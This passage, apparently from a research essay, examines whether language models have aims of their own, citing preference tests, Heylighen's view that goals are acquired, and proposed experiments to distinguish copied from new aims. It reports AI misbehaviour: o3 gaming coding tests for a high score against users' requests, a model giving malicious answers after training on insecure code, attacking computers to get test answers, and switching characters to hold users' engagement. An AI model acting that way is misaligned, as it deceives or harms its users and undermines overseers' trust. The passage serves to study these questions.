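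Marks and colleagues tested a model's preferences without asking about them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to assign one of two tasks, and had it continue the user's text from just before the result. Some of the tasks were ones Claude had readily chosen in earlier tests, and others were ones it had avoided. When heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant a very harmful request, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tendency persisted when the researchers varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, whereas the base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. The preference therefore began to affect the model's predictions during later training. It was probably not accidental, however, since developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests.

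The language models that Molinaro and colleagues tested chose goals differently from people, which might not be expected if models simply copied human aims. Each player in the study's game chose which of six potions to learn to brew. The models still differed from people when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or told two of the models about the original participants. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did not match people. Learning from human text evidently does not reproduce the way people explore. But the models may have treated the game as a test to pass, so their choices are weak evidence that they have lasting aims of their own.

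### The view that goals come from outside

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that current AI systems have no goals of their own. A living thing dies unless it keeps producing its own parts and finding energy. Natural selection has favoured organisms with drives that help them do this, such as thirst and fear, and human values grew out of these drives. A language model does not maintain itself. If its power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it.

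Heylighen argues that a language model gets its goals from users' prompts and its values from human text and feedback. He calls these "acquired preferences", as opposed to inherent values. He also argues that selection for usefulness makes models submissive, so excessive flattery is a more realistic danger than a desire for power.

Some of the evidence supports him. The toxic persona seems to have come from human writing, and Hacker-Opus showed no sign of self-preservation. His argument also explains why an intelligent system need not want what animals want.

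But an aim can come from outside a model without anyone choosing it. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, although its users had not asked for malice and its developers had supplied only flawed code. Heylighen himself compares reinforcement learning to natural selection, because both keep whatever succeeds. If so, training selects for whatever earns reward, which may not be what is useful. A model can then learn to pursue a high score even when that conflicts with its user's request, as late versions of o3 often did in Højmark's coding tests.

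Heylighen could rightly reply that a desire for a high score is still acquired and has no basis in a need to survive. But this matters more for whether AI systems can have feelings, which he also discusses, than for predicting their behaviour. A model that attacks other computers to get a test's answers does the same damage whether its aim is inherent or acquired.

### Telling a copied aim from a new one

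Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect a language model to take its goals from an agent it can already simulate. Pretraining teaches the model to simulate agents with many different goals, and adapting one of them should be easier for gradient descent than building a new source of goals. Human-like characters are also well suited to conversations with users. Marks and colleagues expect this to become less certain as companies do more reinforcement learning, especially if models learn tasks that no human character would perform, such as running many factories directly.

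Researchers could test this idea by combining two existing experiments. They would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text with malicious characters removed, then train both on insecure code. If emergent misalignment depends on the model imitating villains from its pretraining text, the second model should learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly hostile. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources for such a test, but Tice and colleagues have shown that one is feasible for a model with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering would have to be thorough, and the researchers would need to check that the second model still had a concept of malice.

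Looking inside the model could give a second kind of evidence. If blocking every known character during reinforcement learning stopped an unwanted aim from forming while the model still learned its task, the aim would probably be a copy. Nadaf's experiment met only the first condition. Vetter and colleagues point out that their method detects only features that existed before the harmful training, so finding a new aim would require methods that also detect features formed during it.

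A third approach would be to reward a model for something that no text treats as worth wanting. Developers could reward it whenever a task ends with an invented symbol in a certain file, then move the file or block the usual way of changing it. A model that found another way to put the symbol there would be pursuing an outcome that it could not have copied from a story. It might still be doing so only to please the grader, so researchers could borrow Højmark's method and give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether graders want the symbol. The symbol itself would be the aim if both copies kept producing it, but the aim would be reward if only the copy that believed graders wanted the symbol did so.

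Even these tests might miss an aim that none of the model's characters has. Marks and colleagues describe how a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until the user responds. None of the characters would need to want the user's attention, and each might seem harmless when examined separately. To detect the aim, researchers would have to compare many conversations and see which characters the model used with which users.
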